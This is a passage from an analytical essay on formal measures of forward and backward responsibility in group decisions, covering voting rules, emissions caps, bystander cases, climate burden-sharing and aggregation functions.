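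The last row describes a rule that Heitzig studied with Forest Simmons, intended to give every group power in proportion to its size. Each member marks one option as her favourite and one as an acceptable compromise. If everyone marks the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise the chair draws a ballot at random, and the favourite marked on it wins. If the other four members all mark U as their favourite and B as their compromise, the fifth can ensure that B wins by also marking B as her compromise. If she marks A instead, the chair draws a ballot, and U has at least a 4/5 chance of winning. Since she cannot know which compromise the others will choose, even her safest ballot carries a 4/5 risk that U wins. Marking U as her favourite adds the remaining 1/5, and only this part counts as negligent.

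Most of this risk would disappear if the members could agree on a compromise before voting. Heitzig and Hiller argue that voters who could coordinate but don't are more responsible for the result. Whether the committee meets beforehand matters a great deal, particularly under this rule.

### Polls and repeated votes

A poll before the vote doesn't change any of Heitzig and Hiller's measures. People can vote differently from how they answered, so every scenario remains possible, and the measures don't depend on how probable each one is. Even if a poll predicts a landslide for U, a member has as much responsibility as before to help prevent it. If the measures used probabilities, a poll could change them a lot. Suppose it shows that each of the other four members is 90% likely to vote for U. The chance that they split evenly is then about 5%, compared with 37.5% if they toss coins.

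Ignoring the poll makes sense if a U voter wants to use it as an excuse. It makes less sense under plurality, where a voter may learn from the poll which option could beat U. Suppose the poll shows that U and B are almost level and that hardly anyone supports A. A member who still votes for A cannot claim that she did not know which rival to support, but her negligence remains 0 because it is calculated without regard to her beliefs about other voters.

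When a committee votes in more than one round, its members have more than one opportunity to stop U. In the first round of an amendment procedure, the committee chooses between U and an amended version, A. If U wins, a second round puts it against another acceptable option, B. A member who votes for U in both rounds has a total risk of 2. In the first round, the others might have split evenly, with three of them set to vote for U in the second. Her first vote would then have been her last chance to stop U, so it carries a risk of 1. Her second vote also carries a risk of 1, because the others might have split evenly in that round too.

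The negligence measure also gives 2, because voting against U in both rounds carries no risk. Heitzig and Hiller say that all their measures can exceed 1 under this procedure, but by their formulas the other three cannot. Those three measures count responsibility only in the second round, and only for groups that form a majority.

The total of 2 counts the occasions on which she took the risk, as it did for the lifeguard who twice failed to help. It is not a probability, because no single way for the others to vote makes both of her votes decisive. If her first vote was her last chance to stop U, her second could not have mattered. Totals are therefore hard to compare between rules, since a committee could raise them just by adding rounds. Hiller and colleagues later proposed a way of combining successive choices that would keep her total at 1.

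In a runoff, all three options compete in the first round, and any that gets more than half the votes wins outright. Otherwise, unless U comes last, it faces the stronger of its two rivals in a second round. Voting for U in both rounds again carries a total risk of 2. A single member cannot avoid the first-round risk by not voting for U, although Heitzig and Hiller say that voters can. Suppose she votes for A while the others split evenly between U and B. U and B go through to the second round, and U wins if one of B's supporters switches to U. If she had voted for B, B would have won outright. Every first-round ballot therefore carries a risk of 1, as under plurality, and none is negligent. Her negligence for voting for U twice is 1, all from the second round.

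### A vote on a global emissions cap

Heitzig and Hiller also apply their measures to a vote on climate policy, inspired by the economist Martin Weitzman's idea of a World Climate Assembly. Each country proposes a cap on global emissions, and the median proposal becomes the cap. The harm is crossing a climate threshold, such as the point where the loss of an ice sheet becomes irreversible. A higher cap makes this more likely.

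Suppose there are five countries, and that caps of 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 billion tonnes give a 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% chance of crossing the threshold. These figures are only for illustration. One country votes for 600. If two of the others vote for 200 and two for 1,000, its proposal is the median, and the chance of crossing the threshold is 30%. Had it voted for 200, the cap would have been 200 and the chance 0%. No other scenario makes a bigger difference, so the country's risk is 0.3. In general, it equals the probability of crossing the threshold at the cap the country voted for, whatever cap the assembly adopts:

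| Votes of the other four countries | Cap adopted | Chance of crossing the threshold | Degree of the country that voted for 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200, 1,000 | 200 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 200, 400, 800, 1,000 | 600 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 800, 800, 1,000, 1,000 | 800 | 60% | 0.3 |

The negligence measure gives the same values, because a vote for 200 carries no risk. The strict-causation, guaranteed-likelihood and worst-case measures give a single country 0, because it can neither ensure a dangerous cap nor rule one out. For two countries together, the risk is the probability at the higher of the two caps they voted for. For all five together, it is the probability at the cap they adopted.

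This seems a sensible way to judge the votes. A country cannot lower its degree of responsibility by pointing out that others voted for something worse, and unlike in a vote between U and A, the degree reflects how dangerous its proposal was. But the degree covers only one kind of harm. A very low cap might leave poor countries without energy they need, and a country that voted for 200 would have to answer for that risk separately. The degree also covers only the vote, not whether the country then kept its emissions within the cap.

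An example from Heitzig and Hiller's talk illustrates an advantage of the vote over letting countries act in turn. Country A emits either 4 or 2 units, and country B then emits either 6 or 3. A total of 10 units is certain to cross a threshold, 8 units have a 50% chance of crossing it, and 7 or fewer are safe. If A emits 4, it takes a risk of 1, because B might respond with 6 when it would have responded to 2 with 3. If A emits 2, it still takes a risk of 0.5, because B might take advantage of its restraint and emit 6 when it would have responded to 4 with 3. The talk's slides put a question mark beside A's 0.5 in the case where both countries emit little. If countries vote on a cap at the same time, none of them can react to another's vote, and voting for the lowest cap is always safe.

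### Choosing a voting rule

For someone designing a vote, the most useful check is whether each voter has a safe ballot. Majority voting between two options, approval voting and the median vote provide one. Plurality, the runoff and the rule with a compromise option do not, so voters who want to prevent the harm have to guess what the others will do. Providing a safe ballot is fairer to voters and makes it easier to judge those who choose a different one.

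A safe ballot does not make the harm unlikely, because people may still vote for the harm. To estimate how often a rule would lead to harm, a designer needs evidence about how people are likely to vote, and Heitzig and Hiller do not include this. They also take the electorate as given, and in their vote between two options nobody may abstain. If members could abstain and ties went to U, abstaining would carry a risk of 1, because the others might split evenly. Everyone who abstained would then have the same degree of responsibility as someone who voted for the harm. A designer would have to decide whether that is fair, and consider whether a second round might reduce turnout.

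Heitzig and Hiller give everyone one vote. Their risk measure would not be very informative if some people had more. In Braham and van Hees's committee, where a proposal needs 51 of the 100 votes, every member who votes for a harmful proposal takes a risk of 1, because each is decisive in some scenario. But the member with 35 votes is decisive in 11 of the 16 scenarios, while a member with 15 votes is decisive in only 3. This difference seems to matter to the people affected, since *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* found in experiments with weighted votes that people who received unfair allocations mainly punished whoever had proposed them and whoever had the most votes.

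A voter's degree of responsibility also depends on whether voters can see each other's ballots. If all five members vote for U aloud and in turn, the first three still take a risk of 1, but by then U has passed, so the last two take no risk. Opening the ballot lowers the last two members' degrees of responsibility, although everyone votes as before. Later formal work has mostly studied procedures in which people act in turn and can see what others have done. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) excludes simultaneous ballots. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, examine which procedures always leave at least one person responsible, and Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, ask how to divide control over successive decisions so that several people are responsible for any harm.

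## How the two kinds of responsibility are connected

If a group had the power to prevent a harm and the harm happened anyway, we would expect someone in the group to be responsible. Baier and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, which links their strict notion of forward responsibility, the power to guarantee prevention, to the strategic version of backward responsibility.

### Power at the start and power along the way

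Suppose a course of events ended in the harm. A group is strategically backward responsible for the harm if, at some point in that course, it had a strategy certain to prevent the harm from then on, and no smaller part of the group ever had such a strategy. The group must also have known enough to use the strategy, so the strategy has to work from every point the group could not tell apart from the one it had reached.

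The theorem assumes perfect recall, meaning that nobody forgets their own past moves or what they knew when they made them. Under this assumption, a group is forward responsible for a harm exactly when it contains a strategically backward responsible group in every course of events that ends in the harm, and when no smaller part of the group meets this condition.

To see why, write $F(G)$ if group $G$ can guarantee prevention from the start, and $S(G,\rho)$ if it could do so at some point on the harmful course $\rho$. The main step is to show that

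$$F(G)\iff S(G,\rho)\ \text{for every harmful course}\ \rho$$

The left-to-right direction is easy because the start is a point on every course. For the other direction, each harmful course has a first point at which the group could guarantee prevention, and a plan that would have worked from there. The plans for different courses don't conflict, because no course runs through two of these points. If one did, perfect recall would mean that every course through the later point had already passed the earlier one, so the later point would not be the first on any course. The group can therefore combine the plans by acting in any way it likes until it reaches one of these points, then following the plan for that point. Every harmful course passes through such a point, so the combined plan rules them all out. Since $F$ and $S$ pick out the same groups, they also pick out the same smallest groups.

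In the committee's secret ballot, the theorem adds nothing new, because nobody learns anything before the count and the same groups of three are responsible in both senses.

The proof also requires the members of a group to pool what they know. Suppose a nurse can see which of two poisons a patient has swallowed, but the doctor who must choose the antidote cannot. For each poison there is a plan that works, so without pooling the pair would count as backward responsible whichever poison it was. But no single plan would work for both, because the doctor has to do the same thing in either case. Baier and colleagues avoid this problem by crediting the pair with the nurse's knowledge. That is reasonable if she can call the doctor, but otherwise the theorem holds only because the definitions credit the pair with a power they did not have.

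Yazdanpanah and colleagues had earlier connected the two kinds of responsibility along a single course of events. Baier and colleagues object that the earlier definition requires only that a strategy would have worked from the actual point, even if the agent could not have known which point that was. Suppose two people independently choose heads or tails, and a harm follows if they choose differently. On the earlier definition, only the person whose choice comes second in the tree is responsible, although neither knew the other's choice. On the newer definition, they are strategically responsible only as a pair.

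### Four bystanders and three victims

The theorem allows a person's share to change. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a car accident leaves three victims who need first aid immediately. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim. The harm is that at least one victim dies. Any three bystanders can prevent it, so before anyone acts, each has a forward share of 1/4.

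Suppose that bystanders 1 and 3 help and the other two do not. When bystander 4 arrives, one victim still needs help, and she can certainly save him. Baier and colleagues conclude that the only backward responsible group consists of her alone, and they assign her all of the backward responsibility.

Their own theorem rules this out. Bystanders 1, 2 and 3 could have saved everyone without her, so they are a forward responsible group and must contain a backward responsible one in every course of events in which somebody dies. Here it is bystanders 2 and 3, because once bystander 1 had helped, the two of them could have saved the remaining victims. Applying the definitions and the Shapley value to several courses of events gives these shares:

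| Who helps | Bystander 1 | Bystander 2 | Bystander 3 | Bystander 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Bystander 4's share of the responsibility can be as high as 3/4, but never 1. To give her all of it, we would have to count only the groups that could still prevent the death at the last point when anyone could. The theorem would then no longer hold, although this is a natural way to judge her.

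Either way, her position changed before she acted. If we recalculate forward responsibility when she arrives, after bystanders 1 and 3 have helped, she has all of it, because nobody else can now save the third victim. The 1/4 measured her power before the others had acted, so it no longer applied when she had to decide.

The second row also gives 1/6 to bystander 3, who helped. Her share reflects a power that she and bystander 2 had together, just as a committee member who votes for A has a strategic share of 1/5 when U passes. If we assume that nobody would have reacted to anyone else, the causal version describes much better who let the victim die, because it gives 1/2 each to bystanders 2 and 4 and nothing to bystander 3.

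*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) ties the two kinds of responsibility together more tightly. It holds an agent responsible for seeing to an outcome only if she could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last possibility of any other outcome. On this definition, bystander 4 is not responsible for the death, because at the start the other three could have saved everyone whatever she did. The condition may suit an agent who carries out a plan, but it excuses people who come across an emergency halfway through.

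### An upper limit on forward responsibility

Heitzig and Hiller propose a weaker link. At any point, a group's forward responsibility should not exceed the backward responsibility it could still end up with. Otherwise, the group would have some responsibility to prevent the harm that it could never be held to afterwards.

The guaranteed-likelihood, worst-case and negligence measures stay within this limit because each defines forward responsibility as the largest amount that a single available action would add to backward responsibility. A group that takes that action ends up with at least that much backward responsibility, since later choices can add to the total but never reduce it.

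Heitzig and Hiller list the risk measure as an exception because they define its forward responsibility separately, as the group's maximum influence. But they give no counterexample, and their formulas seem to rule one out. If the group follows its worst strategy in the scenario where it has the most influence, each choice worsens the best result still within reach by some amount. The sum of these amounts, averaged over the chance events, is at least the group's maximum influence, so the group has that much backward responsibility in at least one possible outcome.

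The limit is easy to meet because it requires only that a high degree of backward responsibility be possible, even if people who ignore their forward responsibility never incur any. Whether they should incur it is a moral question that the formal definitions do not settle.

### Blame for a responsibility that someone failed to meet

Van de Poel argues that a person can be held to account for failing to meet a forward responsibility or for breaking a duty. *The Food Warden* explains that both are forms of wrongdoing. The distinction between them comes from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who holds that a duty requires an action, while a responsibility requires a result.

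Suppose each committee member has a duty to read the safety study, and the chair has a responsibility to see to it that the committee approves nothing unsafe. A member who did not read the study has broken her duty whatever happens. To hold her accountable for the harm, we must also show that her breach helped to cause it. If she voted for A anyway, it did not. Van de Poel's causal requirement is weaker for the chair. If U passes, we need not identify a particular omission that led to this, because preventing it was the chair's job. She may delegate the checking, but must then make sure that somebody does it. In both cases, an accountable person is blameworthy only if she lacks a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

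Unlike the strategic shares, this account depends on whether people used their power as they should have. Bystander 3 and the member who voted for A both had some power to prevent the harm and used it as they should have, so neither failed, but Bystander 4 did. Bystander 2 is a harder case because she could hope that the two people after her would help. That hope might reduce her blame, but it would be a poor excuse if she had no reason to expect their help.

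The account works less well if we apply the chair's standard to everyone. An ordinary member cannot ensure that U fails, so it would be unfair to say she has failed in her responsibility whenever U passes. Her forward responsibility is to do her part, which makes it more like one of Goodin's duties.

### Responsibility without blame

Conversely, a person's responsibility to put something right might depend on having done wrong. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, denies this for what she calls structural injustice. Such injustice arises when many people and institutions pursue their own aims within accepted rules and together leave large groups open to domination or deprivation.

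Young's main example is the clothing industry. Sweatshop workers may work 10 to 16 hours a day for less than the legal minimum wage, while the retailer they ultimately supply may have thousands of suppliers. Factory owners say that they would go out of business if they paid more, and they may be right. Young still blames owners who break labour law and managers who hire thugs to beat workers. They are guilty under what she calls the liability model, which applies to particular people whose voluntary and informed actions caused a harm. But punishing them does not remove the pressures on factories, and if one factory closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

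Young therefore adds a social connection model, under which everyone who contributes to the unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. A shopper has this responsibility even though nobody can trace a particular worker's treatment to her purchase and it would be wrong to blame her. She can meet it only by joining others, for example in a campaign for better labour laws. The workers share it too, since they have the strongest interest in change and know the conditions best. Young also makes the practical point that people who feel accused tend to defend themselves and look for someone else to blame.

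For Young, forward responsibility still depends on the past, because people have it by contributing to the process that causes the harm, whether or not they are at fault. How much responsibility each participant has depends partly on their power to influence that process. This leaves a gap, because a rich person who buys none of the clothes may be able to do more for the workers than most shoppers, yet has no responsibility through that connection. Young also leaves open how people should divide their limited time among the many injustices they contribute to.

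Critics think Young lets some people off too lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model understates the blame American voters collectively bear for prolonging the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. McKeown, in *Reparations for Caribbean Slavery*, argues for using both models together for injustices with a long history. The liability model is used to identify who should pay reparations, and under the social connection model, everyone involved should help change what remains of the injustice. This seems right, and it is consistent with Young's view, since she did not want to replace the liability model.

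### Who should pay for climate change

Writers on climate policy disagree in the same way, and Hormio reviews their main positions in *Collective responsibility for climate change*. The philosopher Henry Shue argues that states with high emissions, past and present, should accept greater burdens, following the ordinary rule that people clean up their own mess. Darrel Moellendorf rejects duties based on historical emissions, partly because states would pass the cost on to taxpayers born after much of the pollution took place. He argues that affluent, highly developed states should pay because they are able to.

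Both views require figures. The table covers the seven countries that have emitted the most carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1750. The figures are rounded and run to 2023. The emissions data come from the Global Carbon Project and the income data from the World Bank.

| Country | Share of cumulative emissions | Share of world GDP | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 26% | $83,000 |
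| China | 15% | 17% | $13,000 |
| Russia | 7% | 2% | $14,000 |
| Germany | 5% | 4% | $54,000 |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 3% | $49,000 |
| Japan | 4% | 4% | $34,000 |
| India | 3% | 3% | $2,500 |

The United States comes first in every column. Dividing a $100 billion bill by GDP instead of past emissions would cut Russia's share from about $7 billion to about $2 billion, moving it from third place to last among the seven countries. The choice between these two rules makes little difference for most of the others.

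But total GDP is a crude measure of capacity. It would give India about as large a share as the United Kingdom, although the average Briton has about twenty times the income of the average Indian. If we rank the seven by GDP per person instead, China falls from second place to sixth, and Germany and the United Kingdom move up to second and third. A fair measure would probably count only income above what people need to live on, which would leave India with a very small share and China with much less than 17%.

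The ranking by emissions also depends on which emissions we count. Some people argue that nobody should be held responsible for emissions from before they could have known the danger. More than half of the total dates from after 1990, the year of the first IPCC report. If we count only those emissions, China comes first with roughly 22%, ahead of the United States with 18%. Heitzig and Hiller's approach suggests a limit to this excuse. In their stylised version of the 1970s, humanity does not know whether the danger is warming or cooling. Their worst-case measure assigns no responsibility for a wrong guess if there was no way to find out, but full responsibility if humanity could have found out and chose not to.

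To avoid the difficulties, some writers propose that the countries that benefited from emissions should pay, instead of those that produced them. But *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* argues that this rule may face the same objections. To work out what beneficiaries owe for a flood, for example, we would still have to show that climate change caused it.

Heitzig and Hiller also object to measuring backward responsibility by cumulative emissions because climate damage is not proportional to them. Near a critical threshold, a given amount of carbon dioxide can do much more harm than it would elsewhere. Population is an even worse guide to forward responsibility than GDP, though some authors make responsibility proportional to it. It would give India, with about 18% of the world's people, one of the largest shares.

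None of the columns measures forward responsibility in the sense of power to prevent the harm. Every country had one vote on the emissions cap, but outside such an assembly their power is very unequal. China now produces nearly a third of the world's annual emissions from fossil fuels and the United States about an eighth, so China can prevent more future warming by cutting its own emissions than the United States can. A rich country with low emissions can still prevent a good deal of warming by paying for cuts elsewhere. How much a poor country can do often depends on outside funding.

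The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps combines these considerations by putting the duties in order. First, polluters bear the main burden of cutting emissions and should pay for adaptation and compensation. Then those who can help without too great a sacrifice must prevent or compensate for the remaining harm, and must also step in if the polluters do not act. Cripps applies this order to groups of individuals, which avoids treating every citizen of a rich country as rich.

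Her order is more convincing than either ranking alone. Past emissions are the natural starting point for compensation, because compensation is owed for damage somebody did. Capacity matters more for preventing future warming, because giving a country a duty it cannot afford to carry out will not prevent anything. Rich countries with high past emissions have strong duties of both kinds. Russia owes more for the past than it would if only income counted. If it refuses to pay, other countries still have reason to protect the people at risk, though they may fairly ask Russia to repay them.

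## Combining individual contributions into a group's responsibility

Several philosophers deny that degrees of responsibility can be added up like shares of past emissions. The United States has produced 24% of the total and China 15%, so together they have produced 39%. If responsibility worked the same way, a group's degree of responsibility would be the sum of its members' degrees, and everyone's degrees would add up to 1.

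### Is there a fixed total to divide?

Measures based on the Shapley value also set the total at 1, but they can give a group two different shares. Suppose U passes by 5 to 0. Each member's share is 1/5, so members 1, 2 and 3 together have 3/5. Now suppose one person had cast those three votes. She could have changed the result alone, and the other two voters could not have changed it without her, so her share would be 1. The group's share is therefore 3/5 if we add up its members' shares, but 1 if we treat it as a single agent.

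The philosopher Michael Zimmerman raised a more basic objection, which is that there is no total to divide. In Zimmerman's view, a person is no less responsible for an outcome just because others are responsible too. Alex Kaiserman calls the opposite assumption the "pie fallacy". Suppose an assassin shoots someone dead. In a second version, another assassin's equally deadly bullet hits the victim at the same moment. The first assassin does the same thing in both versions, and his shot is enough to kill in both. It is hard to see why the second assassin's presence should halve the first assassin's responsibility.

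The criminal law of complicity treats people in a similar way. Someone who helps with a murder can be guilty of the whole murder, and a second helper does not reduce the first one's guilt. The philosopher Sverdlik examines a doctrine under which four people who push a car and destroy it are each responsible for the destruction of the whole car. Anyone who rejects this would have to say that each is responsible for only part of the outcome, which is particularly awkward when the outcome is a death. The doctrine concerns what each member is responsible for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) distinguishes this shared responsibility from the question of whether the group is also responsible in its own right.

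Compensation, however, has a fixed total. Suppose a smoker who worked with asbestos gets lung cancer, and would have avoided it if either the smoking or the asbestos had been absent. Both pass the but-for test, so adding their contributions counts the disease twice. A court that splits the compensation between them has to scale the figures down because compensation should not exceed the loss. This scaling does not mean that either cause did less than the test implies.

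Shares that add up to 1 are therefore a reasonable way to divide a bill, but we should not assume that they measure how responsible each person is. Heitzig and Hiller note that if they do not, we must either let a group's degree of responsibility exceed 1 or stop adding degrees up. In *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility*, Mellema (1988) tries to separate the factors that affect how responsible each participant is from those that people wrongly think affect it. If Zimmerman is right, the number of participants is of the second kind.

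### Does causation come in degrees?

Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree about the two assassins but disagree about a third version of the story, in which the victim is so hardy that only both bullets together can kill him. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is still as responsible as a lone killer, because causal contribution does not come in degrees. Kaiserman agrees that causation itself is all or nothing, but thinks several events can contribute to a single causing in different degrees, as co-authors can to a book. On this view, each bullet is only part of the cause, so each assassin is less responsible than a lone killer.

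Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the opposite results. The table assumes that the two bullets contribute equally.

| Degree of each assassin | Kaiserman's approach | Chockler and Halpern | Equal shares of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two assassins, either bullet enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two assassins, both bullets needed | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The same reversal occurs when all five committee members vote for U. Chockler and Halpern give each member 1/5 if U needs one vote, 1/3 if it needs three and 1 if it needs five. Kaiserman's approach seems to give 1, 1/3 and 1/5, because each vote is the whole of a sufficient set, a third of one or a fifth of one. Under simple majority, his approach would give a U voter 1/3 whether the vote was 3 to 2 or 5 to 0, because extra votes for U create more sufficient sets without making her vote a smaller part of any of them.

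Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy when they say that responsibility is more diffuse after a one-sided vote. The fallacy is to assume that a fixed total of responsibility is divided among the people responsible. That assumption may explain why their figures look plausible, but their formula does not keep the total fixed. The U voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 3 after a 3 to 2 vote, 2 after 4 to 1 and 5/3 after 5 to 0.

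Zimmerman argues against degrees on the grounds that every cause needs help from other conditions. A lone assassin's bullet kills only if nothing is in its way and the victim is not wearing a bulletproof vest. With the hardy victim, one of the necessary conditions is another person's shot, and Zimmerman sees no reason why this should matter. Kaiserman replies that when we ask who is responsible, we take normal conditions for granted and count only unusual ones as causes. A second gunshot is unusual, so it counts. It would count in the same way if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by itself, which is why Kaiserman does not think the first assassin's responsibility passes to the second.

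This reply makes the degree depend on what is normal. On a committee that always approves whatever the chair proposes, the other members' votes for U might count as normal conditions. A member whose vote completed the majority would then be the whole cause of U's passing, although the same vote on a more independent committee would be only a third of the cause. This difference between the committees seems a poor reason to hold her more responsible.

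Sara Bernstein, who devised the assassin cases, uses them to raise a different problem. The assassins act the same way, with the same intentions, whether or not the victim is hardy. If causation comes in degrees and responsibility varies with it, they are less responsible for his death when he is hardy, although they neither knew about nor controlled his constitution. Bernstein regards this as a new kind of moral luck, meaning luck that affects how we should judge someone. It is easier to accept if the degree of causation describes only what each shot did, since the assassins may then be equally to blame in both cases.

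The question of how much someone caused a harm seems to combine two others. Kaiserman's approach measures how close an act came to being enough for the harm, and Chockler and Halpern's measures how close it came to being necessary. Each assassin's bullet was necessary but not enough if the victim was hardy enough to survive one shot, and enough but not necessary if one shot would have killed him. Both measures are useful, and there may be no further fact about which assassin caused more.

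### A value for each member's decision

Hiller and colleagues do not assume a fixed total. They calculate a group's responsibility in two steps, starting with a value between 0 and 1 for each decision that a member made on the way to the outcome. An aggregation function then combines these values into one number for the group:

$$R(G,w)=\mathrm{agg}(r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

Here $G$ is the group, $w$ is the outcome, and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the values of the members' decisions. The aggregation function must return a single value unchanged, and its result must never fall when one of the values rises. Hiller and colleagues call the values "member contributions", but the values measure increases in probability, not what anyone caused, and are calculated with the guaranteed-likelihood, risk or negligence measure.

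A decision's value can depend on which group we are judging. In one example, two parts of a computer system can each run a costly test on a component, and a fault goes unnoticed if both skip the test. Neither has information about what the other has done. If we judge the first part alone, skipping the test carries a risk of 1 because the second part might skip it too, but if we judge the first part as a member of the pair, skipping carries no risk because the pair can still run the test.

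Hiller and colleagues give the second part a value of 0 as well, which would leave the pair with no responsibility for missing the fault. By their own definition, the value should be 1, because if the first part has already skipped the test, the pair loses its last chance to run it when the second part skips it too.

### The impossibility proof

The goalkeeper example showed that some reasonable axioms conflict. So do these three requirements on the value of a single decision:

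- An action has the same value in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart.
- An action has a value of 0 if it makes a good outcome certain when every alternative would have made a bad one certain.
- An action has a value of 1 if it makes a bad outcome certain when every alternative would have made a good one certain.

Hiller and colleagues prove this with two automated vehicles that approach each other on a two-lane road and will crash unless they get out of each other's way. Each can move to its own left or its own right, and they pass safely only if both make the same choice. The tree shows one car moving first, but the second does not know which way it went. The second and third requirements fix every value for the second car:

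| Second car's move | First car went left | First car went right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 (safe) | 1 (crash) |
| Right | 1 (crash) | 0 (safe) |

The first requirement implies that the two numbers in each row should be equal, since the second car cannot tell which column it is in. They are not equal, so the three requirements contradict each other.

The proof does not depend on how we measure probability or risk. Hiller and colleagues would rather keep the first requirement than the other two, because they think responsibility should not depend on facts outside an agent's knowledge. They suggest limiting the other two to actions that would have the same effect in every situation the agent considers possible. The risk and negligence measures both meet this weaker set of requirements.

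The but-for test does not meet the first requirement. By this test, both cars are responsible if they crash and neither is if they pass safely, which is the right answer if we want to know what caused the crash. The contradiction is a problem only for measures that judge agents by what they knew.

A similar conflict arises for groups. If a measure treats left and right alike and ignores what the cars cannot know, it must assign any group the same degree of responsibility whatever the cars do. That degree is 0, even after a crash, if the group has some way to avoid responsibility. Otherwise, the group is responsible even when the cars pass safely.

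### Four ways to combine the values

Hiller and colleagues compare the sum, the average, the maximum and a function they call the modified product:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)$$

They illustrate it with the operator of a large machine who sees a warning and can either repair the machine or keep using it. Continuing has a 90% chance of causing irreversible damage each time. If the machine survives, the operator faces the same choice again. Continuing has a value of 0.9 and repairing a value of 0.

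| What the operator does | Sum | Average | Maximum | Modified product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Continues once, then repairs | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Continues twice | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Continues twice, then repairs | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

With the average, the operator's late repair of the machine lowers their responsibility, although the earlier risks were just as large. The maximum leaves out the second risk. The sum includes it but exceeds 1. The modified product counts 0.9 for the first decision and adds 0.9 of the remaining 0.1 for the second.

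The next table compares the four functions on the paper's axioms.

| Axiom | Sum | Average | Maximum | Modified product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result stays between 0 and 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a value above 0 raises any result below 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Increasing a value raises any result below 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The result is a linear function of each value | yes | yes | no | yes |
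| A value of 1 makes the result 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Adding a value of 0 changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Repeating the whole list changes nothing | no | yes | yes | no |
| The order of the values does not matter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The result is 0 only if every value is 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two entries differ from the paper's own table, which lists the sum as staying between 0 and 1 and the maximum as something that adding a 0 can change. Both claims are mistaken, because the sum can exceed 1, as the paper's text notes, and adding a 0 to a list of values between 0 and 1 cannot change the largest of them. A calculation in the appendix also shows that the average is linear in each value, although the text beside it states that it is not.

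The modified product fails only the axiom about repeating the list. That is arguably an advantage, since taking the same risk twice is worse than taking it once. Hiller and colleagues also prove that the modified product is the only aggregation function that meets four of the axioms: linearity, the rule that order doesn't matter, the rule that adding a 0 changes nothing, and the rule that a value of 1 makes the result 1.

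The proof adds one value at a time. Let $A$ be the result for the first $n$ values, and let $x$ be the next one. By linearity, the new result has the form $f+gx$, where $f$ and $g$ do not depend on $x$. If $x=0$, the result must still be $A$, so $f=A$. If $x=1$, the result must be 1, so $g=1-A$. The new result is therefore

$$A+(1-A)x=1-(1-A)(1-x)$$

An aggregation function leaves a single value unchanged, so we start with $A=r_1$. Repeating the step for each further value gives the modified product.

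This argument does not use the axiom about order, so the other three are enough. It relies heavily on linearity, which is the hardest axiom to justify on moral grounds. Without linearity, the maximum would also qualify.

The rule about a value of 1 also has a drawback. The modified product gives 1 to the lifeguard who failed the stranger twice, the same value as if he had failed only once.

Hiller and colleagues end with two measures for groups. One applies the modified product to the risk values and the other to the negligence values. Both treat situations alike if the agent cannot tell them apart, and both give 0 to an agent who alone controls what happens and brings about a good outcome. They also have the weaknesses of the values they combine, so the risk version can make responsibility unavoidable and the negligence version may leave nobody responsible.

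In the two-car example, the risk version gives the pair a degree of responsibility of 1 even if they pass safely, and the negligence version gives it 0 even if they crash. Neither is satisfactory for judging the pair's joint behaviour. If we treat their two moves as a single choice by the pair, the risk is 1 for a combination that leads to a crash and 0 for one that does not. This seems right for cars that can signal to each other.

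### Two votes in a random draw

The modified product also gives the wrong total when the chair draws one of the five ballots at random. Suppose members 1 and 2 vote for U. Each raises its chance of winning by 0.2, and together they raise it by 0.4. The sum gives 0.4, but the modified product gives

$$1-(1-0.2)^2=0.36$$

The error grows with the size of the group. If all five members vote for U, it is certain to win, but the modified product gives the committee only 0.67. With a million voters who all vote for U, the figure is about 0.63.

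The modified product is the standard formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, so it suits the machine, which may break down each time the operator continues. In the random draw, the chair draws only one ballot. It cannot be both member 1's and member 2's, so the events are not independent and their chances add up.

In other cases, neither function is right. Suppose two wardens each leave a floodgate open without knowing what the other has done. There is a 20% chance of a storm, and one open gate is enough for the storm to flood the village. Each warden takes a risk of 0.2, because the other might have closed his gate. But together they have raised the chance of a flood by only 0.2, because the same storm would flood the village through either gate.

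| Two people each take a risk of 0.2 | How much they raise the chance of harm together | Function that gives this result |
|---|---|---|
| They vote for U, and the chair draws one of five ballots | 0.4 | sum |
| They skip checks on separate valves, each with an independent 20% chance of a poisonous leak | 0.36 | modified product |
| They leave two gates open before the same possible storm | 0.2 | maximum or average |

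The values are the same in all three rows, so no aggregation function can give the right answer in each. Choosing better axioms would not solve this, because an aggregation function takes only a list of numbers, without information about how the risks are connected. If a group's degree is supposed to measure how much its members together raised the chance of harm, we have to calculate it from the tree.

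### When a group's degree is lower than its member's

Heitzig and Hiller do this in their voting examples by treating a group's votes as one choice. Suppose again that one member votes for U and the other four vote for A. The table starts with the U voter and adds the A voters one at a time.

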